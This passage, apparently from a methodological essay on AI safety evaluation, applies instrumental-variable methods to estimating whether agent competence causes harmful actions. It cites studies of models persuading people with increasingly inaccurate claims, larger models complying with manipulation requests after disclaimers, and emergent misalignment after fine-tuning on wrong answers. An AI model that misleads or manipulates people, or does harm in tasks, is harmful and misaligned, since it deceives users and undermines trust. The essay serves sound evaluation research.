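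They tested the method in simulations based on 798 test groups from Facebook experiments, with seven measures of user behaviour as the causes. They chose the true effects, so they could calculate each method's error. Two-stage least squares had less than 30% of the squared error of an ordinary regression. The new method's error was substantially lower still, close to that of an ideal estimator that knew the true first stage. The Facebook effects had fat tails. In artificial data where extreme effects on one measure were unrelated to effects on the others, the method sometimes failed to improve much on two-stage least squares.

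These simulations are a favourable test because the exclusion restriction held by construction. They also treated the measured averages of the Facebook groups as their true effects. Those averages include some noise, so the simulated experiments were probably a little stronger than the real ones.

### Fitting the first stage on other runs

The bias arises because each run's predicted competence depends partly on that run's own result. If an agent does unusually well by chance in a run and also does harm, that run raises both the average competence and the average harm for its condition. The evaluator can avoid this by predicting each run's competence only from other runs.

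One method splits each condition's runs into halves, A and B, and compares competence in A with harm in B. The luck in the two halves is unrelated, so the confounding disappears, but simply regressing harm in B on competence in A gives an estimate that is too small. Noise in A's averages flattens the line, as random errors in a competence score do. With 25 runs in each half and a true effect of 0.20, the slope would be

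0.20 × 0.02/(0.02 + 1/25) = 0.067.

To correct this, the evaluator uses average competence in A as an instrument for average competence in B:

Cov(competence in A, harm in B) / Cov(competence in A, competence in B).

Only the true effects of the conditions contribute to these covariances, so the ratio converges to bt/t = b. Ordinary two-stage least squares on the same data would give 0.45.

Jackknife estimators use the data more fully. They predict each run's competence from the average competence of the other runs in its condition, and use that prediction as the instrument. Cross-fitting extends the idea to more complicated first stages. The evaluator divides the data into several parts, or folds, trains a machine-learning model on all but one, predicts competence in the fold left out, and repeats this for each fold.

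Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. In the example with 500 conditions of 50 runs and no true effect, the jackknife estimate centres on zero, but its standard error is about 0.07 instead of 0.03. Weaker conditions would increase the standard error further.

Nor do these methods repair a violation of the exclusion restriction. If d is a condition's direct effect on harm, the estimate converges to

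b + Cov(m, d)/t.

With many conditions, unlike with a single hint, direct effects can average out, but not if they tend to be larger in the conditions that raise competence. In an evaluation, for example, the most helpful prompts may also imply the most authority.

### A persuasion experiment with 76,977 participants

The closest large application of these ideas to language models is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). British adults discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The three studies used 19 models and 707 issues. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, for 76,977 participations.

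The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model, one of eight persuasion strategies for the model's prompt, and whether the model received personal information about the participant. In the second and third studies, they also varied whether the model had further training or assistance designed to make it persuasive. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect of a condition is the difference between its average final rating and the control group's. This difference averaged 9.4 points across conditions.

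Larger models were generally more persuasive. The researchers gave one set of open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 1.83 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, the increase was 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85).

### Why random assignment does not identify the effect of scale

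Random assignment identifies the effect of talking to each model, but nobody randomly assigned compute to the models. The capability quartiles in *Propensity Inference* had the same problem. We can write the effect of model k as

effect(k) = a + c × log₁₀(compute of k) + u(k),

where u(k) is the contribution of everything else about the model. Random assignment of people gives an unbiased estimate of the left side. It does not make u(k) unrelated to compute, which a regression needs in order to estimate c.

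Two versions of GPT-4o show how large u(k) can be. They probably used about the same compute, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. That is more than the 3.19 points that Hackenburg and colleagues, using all the models, predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. If an evaluator used the assigned model as an instrument for scale, this pair would violate the exclusion restriction, since the choice between the two versions changes persuasion without changing scale.

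Giving the open models the same post-training removes one important part of u(k), so the figure of 1.83 is better evidence about scale than 0.32. These models still come from only two families, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, and the two with by far the most compute are both Llamas. But the difference between the families does not seem to create the trend, because persuasion also rises with compute within each family. If we fit separate lines through the first study's results, it rises by about 2.7 points for each tenfold increase in compute in the seven Qwen models and 2.1 in the three Llama models.

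Scale could still matter in commercial models, despite the slope of 0.32. The interval for that slope includes 1.83, although a joint analysis found a statistically significant difference between the two slopes. The compute figures for several of these models are third-party estimates, and random errors in them would flatten the slope. Developers' post-training could also hide an effect of scale if it happened to make the smaller models more persuasive.

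### Linking persuasion to the number of claims

To find out how the models persuaded people, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call "information density". The prompt that asked for facts and evidence produced the most claims and was the most persuasive, at 10.6 points versus 8.3 for a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38).

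A second analysis covered all the randomised conditions and used the two-stage method described above. In the first stage, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicted the number of claims from the study, model, post-training, prompt and personalisation. The researchers used cross-fitting, so no conversation contributed to its own prediction. In the second stage, they regressed final opinions on the predicted number of claims, initial opinions and the study.

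They then compared the fit of this regression with two others. One left out the predicted claims, and the other added the best available prediction of opinion change in each condition. On this scale, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among the developer-trained models. The researchers call this an association when describing the analysis, but later call information density a "key mechanism" behind the gains in persuasion. That causal claim depends on the instrumental variable assumptions.

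### Testing the analysis against the assumptions

Information density is not a measure of capability, because it can change with the prompt while the model's ability stays the same. In the third study, the same models made 21.8 claims per conversation when prompted to give facts and 2.4 when prompted to listen first. Persuasion is not a measure of propensity either, because every model was instructed to persuade. Even if all the assumptions held, the analysis would therefore estimate how the number of claims affects opinions, not how capability affects the choice to do harm.

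**Relevance** clearly holds for the prompts, and bias from many instruments is negligible. In the first set of conversations, the average number of claims under each of the eight prompts had a variance of about 5.4 across prompts, and the sampling variance of each average was at most 0.015. By the formula above, less than 0.3% of the ordinary regression's bias would remain.

Randomising the prompts makes them satisfy independence, but it does not do the same for features of the models. The random forest treated the model as one of its conditions, so part of the 44% comes from comparing models that differ in many ways. This problem probably affects the 75% more, because there are few developer-trained models and the most persuasive ones also made the most claims when the prompt asked for facts.

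Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after being assigned a condition, and there was some evidence that the rate varied between conditions. The main results stayed almost the same when the researchers assumed that these people had not changed their minds.

The exclusion restriction is the weakest point. If prompts affect opinions only by changing the number of claims, and every claim has the same effect, dividing a prompt's effect on opinion by its effect on claims should give about the same answer for every prompt. In the third study, compared with the basic prompt, it does not:

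| Strategy in the prompt | Change in claims | Change in persuasion (points) | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +17.5 | +2.8 | 0.16 |
| Parliamentary debate | +8.4 | +1.2 | 0.14 |
| Free choice of strategies | +8.1 | +1.9 | 0.23 |
| Other people agree | +7.6 | −0.9 | −0.12 |
| Storytelling | +2.6 | −0.8 | −0.31 |
| Listening first | −2.0 | −3.5 | 1.76 |
| Appeal to moral values | −2.2 | −1.8 | 0.81 |

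A line through these prompts and the basic one has a slope of about 0.26 points per claim, which hides the variation between prompts. Some of that variation may be chance, since the storytelling ratio, for example, is compatible with a small positive effect. The first few claims may also matter more than later ones, which would explain why the ratios are highest for the two prompts that reduced the number of claims.

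Neither explanation accounts for the 2.1-point difference in persuasive effect between the debate prompt and the prompt about other people's agreement. The difference is more than four standard errors, though each prompt produced about 12 or 13 claims. Either the prompts affect opinions through something other than claims, such as tone, or claims about what other people think persuade less than other claims do. In the second case, the number of claims combines different versions of a treatment, so an effect "per claim" has no single meaning.

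A procedure for choosing replies provides further evidence that a condition can affect persuasion by a route other than the number of claims. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model trained on earlier conversations chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With the open models in the second study, this added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The other 85% probably came from something else about the chosen replies.

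Monotonicity is plausible between the prompt that asks for facts and the one that tells the model to listen first. It is hard to defend for the two prompts that each average about 12 or 13 claims, because each probably produces more claims than the other in some conversations.

The explained share of 44% could also be misleading if these assumptions fail. Suppose every prompt that adds claims also makes the model sound more confident, and each change causes half of the increase in persuasion. The number of claims would then predict all the variation between prompts but cause only half of it.

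### The loss of factual accuracy

The same conditions had an effect that is closer to harmful behaviour. The researchers used a language model with web search to rate how accurate each claim was, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, it rated 81% of claims as accurate. Asking for facts reduced this share in the most persuasive models:

| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, facts prompt |
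|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 82% | 72% |

Because the researchers randomised the prompts, we know the prompts caused these drops. The number of inaccurate claims rose by a larger factor than their percentage did, because GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when asked for facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. It probably went from about two inaccurate claims per conversation to more than nine.

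Dividing the effect on inaccuracy by the effect on persuasiveness would not validly estimate how much a capability (persuasiveness) causes a harm (inaccuracy). The inaccurate claims came before the final rating of opinion, so the change of opinion cannot have caused them. The prompt also affects accuracy directly by calling for more facts, which may be more than a model can state accurately.

Inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 points higher than with the ordinary facts prompt. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the instruction changed accuracy so little, this is a weak test of whether false claims persuade. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate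 claims were not more persuasive either.

As with persuasion, the relationship between scale and accuracy differed between the two groups of models. Among the open models with the same post-training, larger models were more accurate. Among developer-trained models, the rate of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for the much older and smaller GPT-3.5, and 12.5 points higher for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that post-training alone can cause a drop in accuracy of that size, so an evaluator who looked only at the newest commercial models might conclude that capability makes models less truthful when post-training could be the cause.

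## Can a violated assumption be detected, or its damage bounded?

In the persuasion experiment, the estimated effect per claim differed so much between prompts that at least one assumption had to be wrong. An evaluator with only one hint may not detect a wrong assumption, because two very different explanations can predict exactly the same data.

The tool-documentation example shows this. Suppose that the exclusion restriction holds and passing the checkpoint raises compliers' harm rate by 20 percentage points. Or suppose that the clearer documentation directly raises harm by 3 points in every type of run, and passing adds only 5 points among compliers. The numbers of harmful runs could be:

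| Type of run (per 1,000) | No direct effect: standard | No direct effect: clearer | 3-point direct effect: standard | 3-point direct effect: clearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes (400) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 72 |
| Never passes (400) | 20 | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Passes only with help (200) | 20 | 60 | 32 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 100 | 140 |

The evaluator can see whether a run passed and whether it did harm, but not which type it belongs to. Under both explanations, the standard documentation gives 60 harmful runs that passed and 40 that failed, and the clearer version gives 120 that passed and 20 that failed. No test of these counts can therefore separate the explanations, however many runs there are. More generally, data can never prove the exclusion restriction, although they can sometimes refute it.

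### Inequalities that a valid instrument must satisfy

When the instrument and competence each have two values, some results are impossible if the assumptions hold. The runs that pass and do harm with the standard documentation are all always-takers. Under exclusion, the same share of always-takers passes and does harm with the clearer version, and compliers can only add to it. The same reasoning applies to the other combinations, so for both values of y,

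P(Y = y, C = 1 | Z = 1) ≥ P(Y = y, C = 1 | Z = 0),

P(Y = y, C = 0 | Z = 0) ≥ P(Y = y, C = 0 | Z = 1).

These inequalities follow from random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity, the conditions that *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) sets out for a binary instrument. Each difference is the share of runs that are compliers with that result, and a share cannot be negative:

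| Result | Standard | Clearer | Implied share of compliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, harm | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Pass, no harm | 34% | 48% | 14% |
| Fail, harm | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Fail, no harm | 56% | 38% | 18% |

The example satisfies all four inequalities. But suppose that 50 of the 400 runs that failed with the clearer documentation had ended in harm, instead of 20. Runs that failed and did harm would then make up 5% of all runs with the clearer version and 4% with the standard one, which implies an impossible complier share of −1%. Since the evaluator assigned the documentation at random, either exclusion or monotonicity would have to be false, unless the difference arose by chance. The standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points.

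Satisfying the inequalities is weak evidence of validity. The explanation with a 3-point direct effect satisfies them too, because it produces the same counts as the explanation with no direct effect. If we add a direct effect among never-takers to the latter, it breaks an inequality only when it exceeds 5 points. The harm that compliers do when they fail with the standard documentation masks a smaller effect. *Testing Instrument Validity with Covariates* (2021) describes other violations that are hard to detect this way.

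A stronger instrument has more compliers, so a larger direct effect can go undetected. *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) reports simulations in which a related test also became less effective as the instrument grew stronger. This matters less because a given direct effect also causes less bias when the instrument is strong.

### Applying the prompt where it cannot change competence

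The most practical test for evaluators is to use the prompt on tasks where it cannot change whether the agent passes. Any change in harm must then be a direct effect of the prompt. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (Lal, Lockhart and colleagues, 2023) recommends this zero-first-stage test when researchers can identify some never-takers.

For the tool documentation, the evaluator would pick tasks that the model passed in all of many earlier runs, or in none of them, with both versions. New runs of these tasks would then get one version or the other at random. If the pass rate stays the same and harm rises by 3 points, the evaluator subtracts those 3 points from the 4-point rise in the main experiment. The estimated effect of passing falls from 0.20 to

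(0.04 − 0.03) / 0.20 = 0.05.

The correction assumes that the direct effect is the same on the tasks in the main experiment as on the tasks used to measure it, which may be false. Mouzouni's puzzle framing, for example, had a much larger effect when the weakness was easy to find than when it was hard. Testing both kinds of task gives some idea of how much the effect varies. Suppose it is 5 points on tasks the model always passes and 1 point on tasks it never passes. If the effect is also 5 points for always-takers and 1 point for never-takers in the main experiment, and somewhere between the two for compliers, the average direct effect is between 2.6 and 3.4 points. The corrected estimate is then between 0.07 and 0.03.

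An evaluator could also keep the original tasks and give every agent a tool that is already set up correctly. The documentation could no longer change the setup, so the evaluator would measure the documentation's direct effect on the same tasks, including those where it normally makes a difference. However, an agent given a working tool may behave differently from one that had to set it up.

A constant pass rate can also hide a change in competence. An agent that always passes may pass faster with the clearer documentation and have more time left to explore the live system. The resulting harm would look like a direct effect, although it came from greater competence. Recording the number of steps or the quality of the setup would help reveal the change.

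The test needs many runs. If harm rises from 10% to 13% with 1,000 runs in each group, the standard error of that rise is about 1.4 points. Including this uncertainty in the corrected estimate of 0.05 gives a 95% interval from about −0.15 to 0.25. Even a result of zero would not rule out a direct effect of 2.8 points, which would reduce the uncorrected estimate from 0.20 to 0.06.

The evaluator must choose the tasks from earlier runs, not from the experiment's own results. *Moving Away from the Joneses to Move Ahead* (2021), a study of migration and conspicuous spending, used migration networks as an instrument and estimated the networks' direct effect among people who had not migrated. But if networks influence who leaves, people who stay despite a strong network may differ from those who stay with a weak one.

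The same mistake would create a false direct effect in the documentation example, even with a valid instrument. Among runs that failed, the harm rate is 6.7% with the standard documentation and 5% with the clearer version. Among runs that passed, it is 15% with the standard documentation and 20% with the clearer version. The rates differ because the clearer documentation moves compliers from the failing group to the passing group.

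A popular regression test has this flaw. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) describes how some researchers regress the outcome on both the treatment and the instrument, and expect a valid instrument to have no significant effect. Lal and colleagues call the test flawed. With the original counts, the regression would average the two differences above and give an estimated direct effect of about 1.7 points, even if the true direct effect were zero. With enough runs, that false effect would be statistically significant.

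If the evaluator suspects a particular route, measuring it is a better option. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* gives the example of an instrument that should affect farmers' access to credit but not to insurance, so researchers can test whether it changes access to insurance. An evaluator could similarly test whether the clearer documentation makes agents say they suspect they are being tested before they reach the checkpoint. This would detect only routes the evaluator has thought of and can measure.

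### Do several instruments agree?

If two hints affect harm only through competence, and competence has the same effect in every run, both hints should give the same estimate apart from chance. Over-identification tests check this. One version calculates

Q = Σ (bⱼ − b̄)² / SEⱼ²,

where bⱼ is the estimate from hint j, SEⱼ is its standard error, and b̄ is the average of the estimates, weighted by precision. With two hints, a value of Q above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. The test needs at least two instruments because a single estimate has nothing to disagree with.

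Suppose a second experiment of 2,000 runs tests a worked example of the setup, and the example raises the pass rate by 10 points and harm by 0.5 points. This gives an estimate of 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the clearer documentation. Q is about 1, so chance could explain the gap. If both experiments had ten times as many runs and gave the same estimates, Q would be about 9.5, and the evaluator would reject the assumption that both hints are valid and measure the same effect.

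Hints with the same flaw can agree on the wrong answer. Suppose that the true effect is 0.05 and both hints mention the harmful command:

| Hint | Rise in pass rate | Harm through passing | Direct effect | Total rise in harm | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 20 points | 1 point | 3 points | 4 points | 0.20 |
| Worked example | 10 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 2 points | 0.20 |

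The estimates are identical because the more helpful hint also has a proportionally larger direct effect. Q is zero, and the test detects nothing.

Valid hints can also give different estimates. In the earlier example with hard and easy tasks, a hint that helps only on hard tasks would give an estimate of 0.05, and one that helps only on easy tasks would give 0.40. *Testing for homogeneous treatment effects in linear and nonparametric instrumental variable models* (2022) proposes a separate test of whether the effect varies, using an additional variable that need not be a valid instrument. An evaluator could start by comparing the two hints on tasks of similar difficulty.

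When the estimates disagree, the evaluator can report the range from the smallest to the largest, which economists call the falsification adaptive set. Apfel and Windmeijer (2026), in *The Generalized Falsification Adaptive Set*, explain that this range contains the true effect if at least one instrument is valid and the others fail only by affecting the outcome directly. They note that such direct effects are the natural concern when researchers assign the instruments at random. The result does not account for sampling error, and it assumes that competence has the same effect in every run.

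Comparing the instrumental estimate with the ordinary one can also help detect a violation. Lal and colleagues reanalysed 70 instrumental variable designs from political science and found that the instrumental estimate was larger than the ordinary regression's in 68 and at least five times as large in 24. Researchers often use instruments because they expect the ordinary estimate to be too large, so this pattern is suspicious. Among the studies without a randomised instrument, the gap was widest when the instrument was weak, as we would expect if weak first stages were magnifying direct effects. The 12 experimental designs showed almost no such relationship. In the documentation example, the instrumental estimate is 0.20 and the ordinary one 0.12. An evaluator who expected confounding to exaggerate the ordinary estimate has reason to look harder for a direct effect, although the gap could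 also arise because compliers respond more strongly than other runs.

### Assuming a range of direct effects

If the evaluator cannot measure the direct effect, the next best option is to ask how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. The economists Timothy Conley, Christian Hansen and Peter Rossi developed a widely used method for this. The evaluator assumes a direct effect g, subtracts it from the reduced form, and recalculates the estimate. In the documentation example, this gives (0.04 − g)/0.20:

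| Assumed direct effect | Estimated effect of passing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| −1 point | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 |
| 0 points | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| +1 point | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 |
| +2 points | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 |
| +3 points | 0.05 | −0.09 to 0.19 |
| +4 points | 0 | −0.14 to 0.14 |

The estimate stays positive until the direct effect reaches 4 points, but it loses statistical significance at about 1.2 points. Taylor and Wulff (2026), in *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models*, assess sign and significance separately in their own applications, because a direct effect far too small to change an estimate's sign can still make it statistically insignificant.

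An evaluator who is confident only that the direct effect is between −1 and +4 points can combine all the intervals, which gives −0.14 to 0.39. In large samples, the combined interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, provided the direct effect is in the assumed range. An evaluator who thinks the direct effect is probably near 2 points could represent that belief with a bell curve centred at 2, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimate would then be 0.10, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.27. This interval is narrower because the bell curve gives extreme direct effects low probability.

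The range is an assumption that the data can't correct, so an evaluator who wants a positive result could choose a range that favours one. Taking the range from a zero-first-stage test, or fixing it before seeing the results, would be more convincing.

Evaluators should also state the direct effect in percentage points. Because harm is a yes-or-no outcome, some researchers use a probit model, which assumes that harm occurs when an unobserved score crosses a threshold. The direct effect is a shift in that score, which can be expressed on more than one scale. Taylor and Wulff show that the shift is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times as large on one common scale as on another, where ρ is the correlation between the unobserved causes of competence and of harm. If ρ is 0.8, confusing the scales misstates the direct effect by a factor of 1.67.

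### Bounds on the average effect

Bounds don't require choosing a single direct effect or assuming that every run responds in the same way. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl derived the narrowest possible bounds on the average effect over all runs, assuming that the instrument is random and satisfies exclusion, but not assuming monotonicity.

The first step is to bound the harm rate if every run passed. With the clearer documentation, 12% of runs passed and did harm, and 40% failed. We do not know how many of the failed runs would have done harm if they had passed, so the rate could be anything from 12% to 52%. The same calculation with the standard documentation gives 6% to 66%. Under exclusion, both ranges describe the same quantity, so it must lie in their overlap, which is 12% to 52%. The corresponding overlap for the harm rate if every run failed is 4% to 44%. The average effect of passing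 is therefore between −32 points (12 − 44) and +48 points (52 − 4).

Balke and Pearl's method can give narrower bounds than this simple overlap, but not with these data. The bounds here are the same as those we found earlier by assuming monotonicity, so dropping that assumption does not widen them. If the ranges had not overlapped, the evaluator would have known that an assumption was false.

The bounds are 80 points wide because the documentation leaves the result of 80% of runs unchanged. More runs would not narrow the bounds. A hint that raised the pass rate from 5% to 95% would give bounds only 10 points wide, but few hints have that large an effect.

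*Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) connects these bounds to sensitivity analysis by relaxing the exclusion assumption by degrees. One way to do this is to limit how far the documentation can change the harm rate at a fixed checkpoint result. The bounds in our example widen to about −35 and +51 points with a limit of 3 points, and to −44 and +56 points with no limit. Bounds with no limit are always 100 points wide and always include zero.

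Diegert and colleagues applied their method to a study that used the weather as an instrument to estimate how a film's opening-weekend audience affects later attendance. The estimated effect was positive if the instrument was perfectly valid, but relatively small violations of that assumption made the data compatible with no effect.

### Estimators that allow some invalid instruments

In Mendelian randomisation, geneticists use genetic variants as instruments, for example to estimate how body weight affects blood pressure. They often have many variants and good reason to doubt some of them, because a variant that raises body weight may also affect blood pressure in another way, which violates exclusion.

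With p instruments, the data provide p equations of the form

effect on outcome = b × effect on exposure + direct effect.

The p direct effects and b are all unknown, which is one unknown too many to solve for. Every method therefore needs a further assumption.

*Instrumental Variables Estimation With Some Invalid Instruments* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) shows that the causal effect can be estimated if more than half of the instruments are valid, even if nobody knows which ones. In large samples, the valid instruments all give the same estimate, and fewer than half of the instruments can share any other value. If five hints give estimates of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.35, the majority rule selects 0.05. Taking the median is a simple way to apply the rule.

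If two of the hints that gave 0.05 had instead given 0.20, the median would be 0.20, whichever answer was true. A weaker condition, the plurality rule, requires only that the valid instruments form the largest group that agrees. Hartwig, Davey Smith and Bowden (2017), in *Robust inference in summary data Mendelian randomization*, use a similar idea and estimate the effect from the most common value. Kang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments*, point out that evaluators can check whether more than half of the instruments agree. If they don't, the majority rule is probably false. These methods generally assume that the exposure has the same effect in every case, so valid hints that help on different tasks may not form a group.

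Egger regression allows every instrument to be invalid. Bowden, Davey Smith and Burgess (2015), in *Mendelian randomization with invalid instruments*, adapted it from a test for bias in collections of medical studies. With prompts as the instruments, it would plot each prompt's effect on harm against its effect on the pass rate and fit a line that need not pass through zero. The prompts would first be coded so that all raise the pass rate. The intercept estimates the prompts' average direct effect on harm, and the slope estimates the effect of passing.

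Suppose four prompts raise the pass rate by 5, 10, 20 and 40 points. Each has a direct effect on harm of 3 points, and the true effect of passing is 0.05, so harm rises by 3.25, 3.5, 4 and 5 points. Dividing each rise in harm by the rise in pass rate gives separate estimates that range from 0.125 to 0.65, with a median of 0.275. But a line through the four results has an intercept of 3 and a slope of 0.05, which correctly recover the direct effect and the effect of passing.

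The slope is correct only if the direct effects are unrelated to how much the prompts raise the pass rate. If each direct effect were 0.15 times the rise in the pass rate, harm would rise by 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. The line would then have an intercept of zero, wrongly indicating no direct effect, and an incorrect slope of 0.20.

Egger regression is also imprecise. In simulations by Bowden and colleagues with 25 valid genetic instruments and a real effect, it detected the effect in 12% to 35% of datasets, depending on the sample size, while the standard method detected it in 50% to 98%. In other simulations, where the direct effects did not cancel out, testing the intercept detected the problem in only 17% of datasets with 10 instruments, but in 94% of those with 150.

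Their analysis of blood pressure and heart disease shows how this can mislead. The standard method found strong evidence that higher systolic pressure increases the risk, but Egger regression reduced the estimate by nearly three-quarters, and it was no longer significant. The Egger estimate was too uncertain to be evidence of no effect. Its wide interval was consistent with randomised trials, which show that lowering blood pressure reduces the risk.

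### Prompts written by one team

These assumptions are hard to defend for a set of prompts that one team wrote for one purpose. If the team writes everything in an official tone, every prompt may imply authority, which would make them all invalid. The majority rule would then fail, and similar prompts might agree on a wrong answer. Ten rewordings of a hint count as ten instruments in the calculation, but they provide little more evidence of validity than one.

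Egger regression could correct for the official tone if the tone had the same effect on harm in every prompt. But a prompt that explains more about a tool will often help the agent more and also reveal more ways to misuse the tool. Bowden and colleagues warn that their assumption also fails when instruments act through a confounder. Effort is a likely confounder, since a prompt that makes an agent try harder could increase both its chance of passing and its willingness to take risks. In 2014, Kang and colleagues doubted that a closely related assumption would hold in most genetic studies. There is even more reason to doubt it with prompts, because the same sentence may both help the agent and directly affect harm.

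Evaluators can help by designing instruments that differ from one another. Separate teams could write hints without seeing one another's work, and some conditions could raise competence by other means, such as a larger reasoning budget. Evaluators could also randomise a prompt's tone and stated permissions independently of its technical content, so that neither varies with how much the prompt helps.

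Combining instruments is especially useful when their likely flaws have opposite effects. The clearer documentation may imply permission and raise harm directly, while extra reasoning before the checkpoint may help the agent recognise harm and lower it directly. If the documentation gave an estimate of 0.20 and the extra reasoning gave 0.02, the true effect would lie between them, apart from sampling error, even though neither instrument was valid. This holds only if the evaluator is right about the direction of both flaws and competence has the same effect on the runs that each condition helps.

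## Can capability be changed directly instead?

Prompts don't change a model's weights, so they can only change how well it performs in a run. To change what the model can do, an evaluator has to train it differently or remove some of its knowledge. An evaluator can also make stronger changes within a run than prompts do, such as setting the model's reasoning effort or giving it the answer to part of the task. All of these change something besides capability, so each needs a control with the same side effects but no gain in capability.

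### Model sizes and checkpoints

If a developer trains models of several sizes on the same data with the same methods, differences in training cannot explain why one does more harm than another. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which compares sizes within a family, found that Google's Gemma-3 models gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of prompts at 1 billion parameters (weights), 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often wrote an ethical disclaimer and then complied in full. When a prompt asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down, the smallest model refused and the largest wrote a script. The smallest model may be less willing to help with manipulation, or it may refuse anything that sounds suspicious. Testing the models on harmless requests with similar wording would help separate these explanations.

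Other families show no steady trend. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, found delusional behaviour in 18.0% of responses from the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 11.2% from the middle one and 15.6% from the largest.

Even the same training recipe can affect models of different sizes differently. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how much computation it took to reduce each problem to a fixed level. For risky dispositions, the computation grew as N^0.48, where N is the model's size, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much. But each training example takes roughly ten times as much computation in the larger model, so it probably needed only about 30% as many examples. Giving every model the same number of examples would then correct the larger model more thoroughly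 and make it look safer. This was a pilot study, and the exponent varied from −0.05 for false answers to 0.89 for sycophancy, where the data were too uncertain to classify the trend. An evaluator could check for this effect by comparing models of each size with and without safety training, using several training seeds for each.

Checkpoints from a single training run are all the same size, but later ones have learned from more text of every kind, including text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data improved alignment more than removing discussion of misaligned AI did. To isolate capability, an evaluator could train two copies of one checkpoint further, one on technical text and the other on an equal amount of non-technical text. Both sets of text would exclude discussion of AI, and both copies would then receive the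 same post-training.

### Fine-tuning on a skill

A cheaper option is to fine-tune some copies of a model on a skill and give the others a placebo, meaning the same amount of training that doesn't teach the skill. The same questions with wrong answers may seem like a good placebo, since the subject, length and format would match.

Using wrong answers as a placebo would be a serious mistake. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. An evaluator who used the wrong mathematics answers as a placebo would conclude that mathematical skill greatly reduces harm, although training on wrong answers caused the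 difference. Correct answers about an unrelated skill make a better placebo.

The evaluator also has to check whether fine-tuning damaged the model, because lost ability can look like misalignment. A false statement may be a lie or a sign that the model has forgotten the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked this after training models on two false facts, one about the Brexit referendum and one about German cannabis law. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about one point of the original model's, so lost knowledge does not explain the misalignment. Instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower than those of copies trained on the true facts, so the models did lose some ability.

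Domingues and colleagues made a similar check in their study of emergent misalignment. They tested science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and flagged any model whose average fell by more than 5 points while misalignment rose. Their misalignment score is the rise in the rate of bad behaviour divided by the largest rise possible:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

| Model | Change in capability | Misalignment score |
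|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −6.7 points | 0.565 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −5.9 points | 0.217 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.3 points | 0.220 |

Lost ability may account for part of Ministral's high score. It probably doesn't fully explain misalignment, because the two Gemma models scored nearly the same although only one lost ability. The other five models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability.

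These averages can miss other damage. Qwen3-8B's capability rose by 1 point, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. The benchmark leaves incoherent answers out of the misalignment score, so the scores before and after fine-tuning are based on different sets of answers. Reporting harmful answers as a share of all answers would avoid this.

Both studies changed a model's behaviour and checked that its capability stayed the same. To estimate the effect of capability, an evaluator has to train a model in a skill, confirm that it learned the skill, and then measure its behaviour. Qwen3.8-27B had a misalignment score of only 0.001, perhaps because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. If skill training had as little effect, an evaluator who found no change in harm would learn nothing about the effect of capability.

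### Removing knowledge

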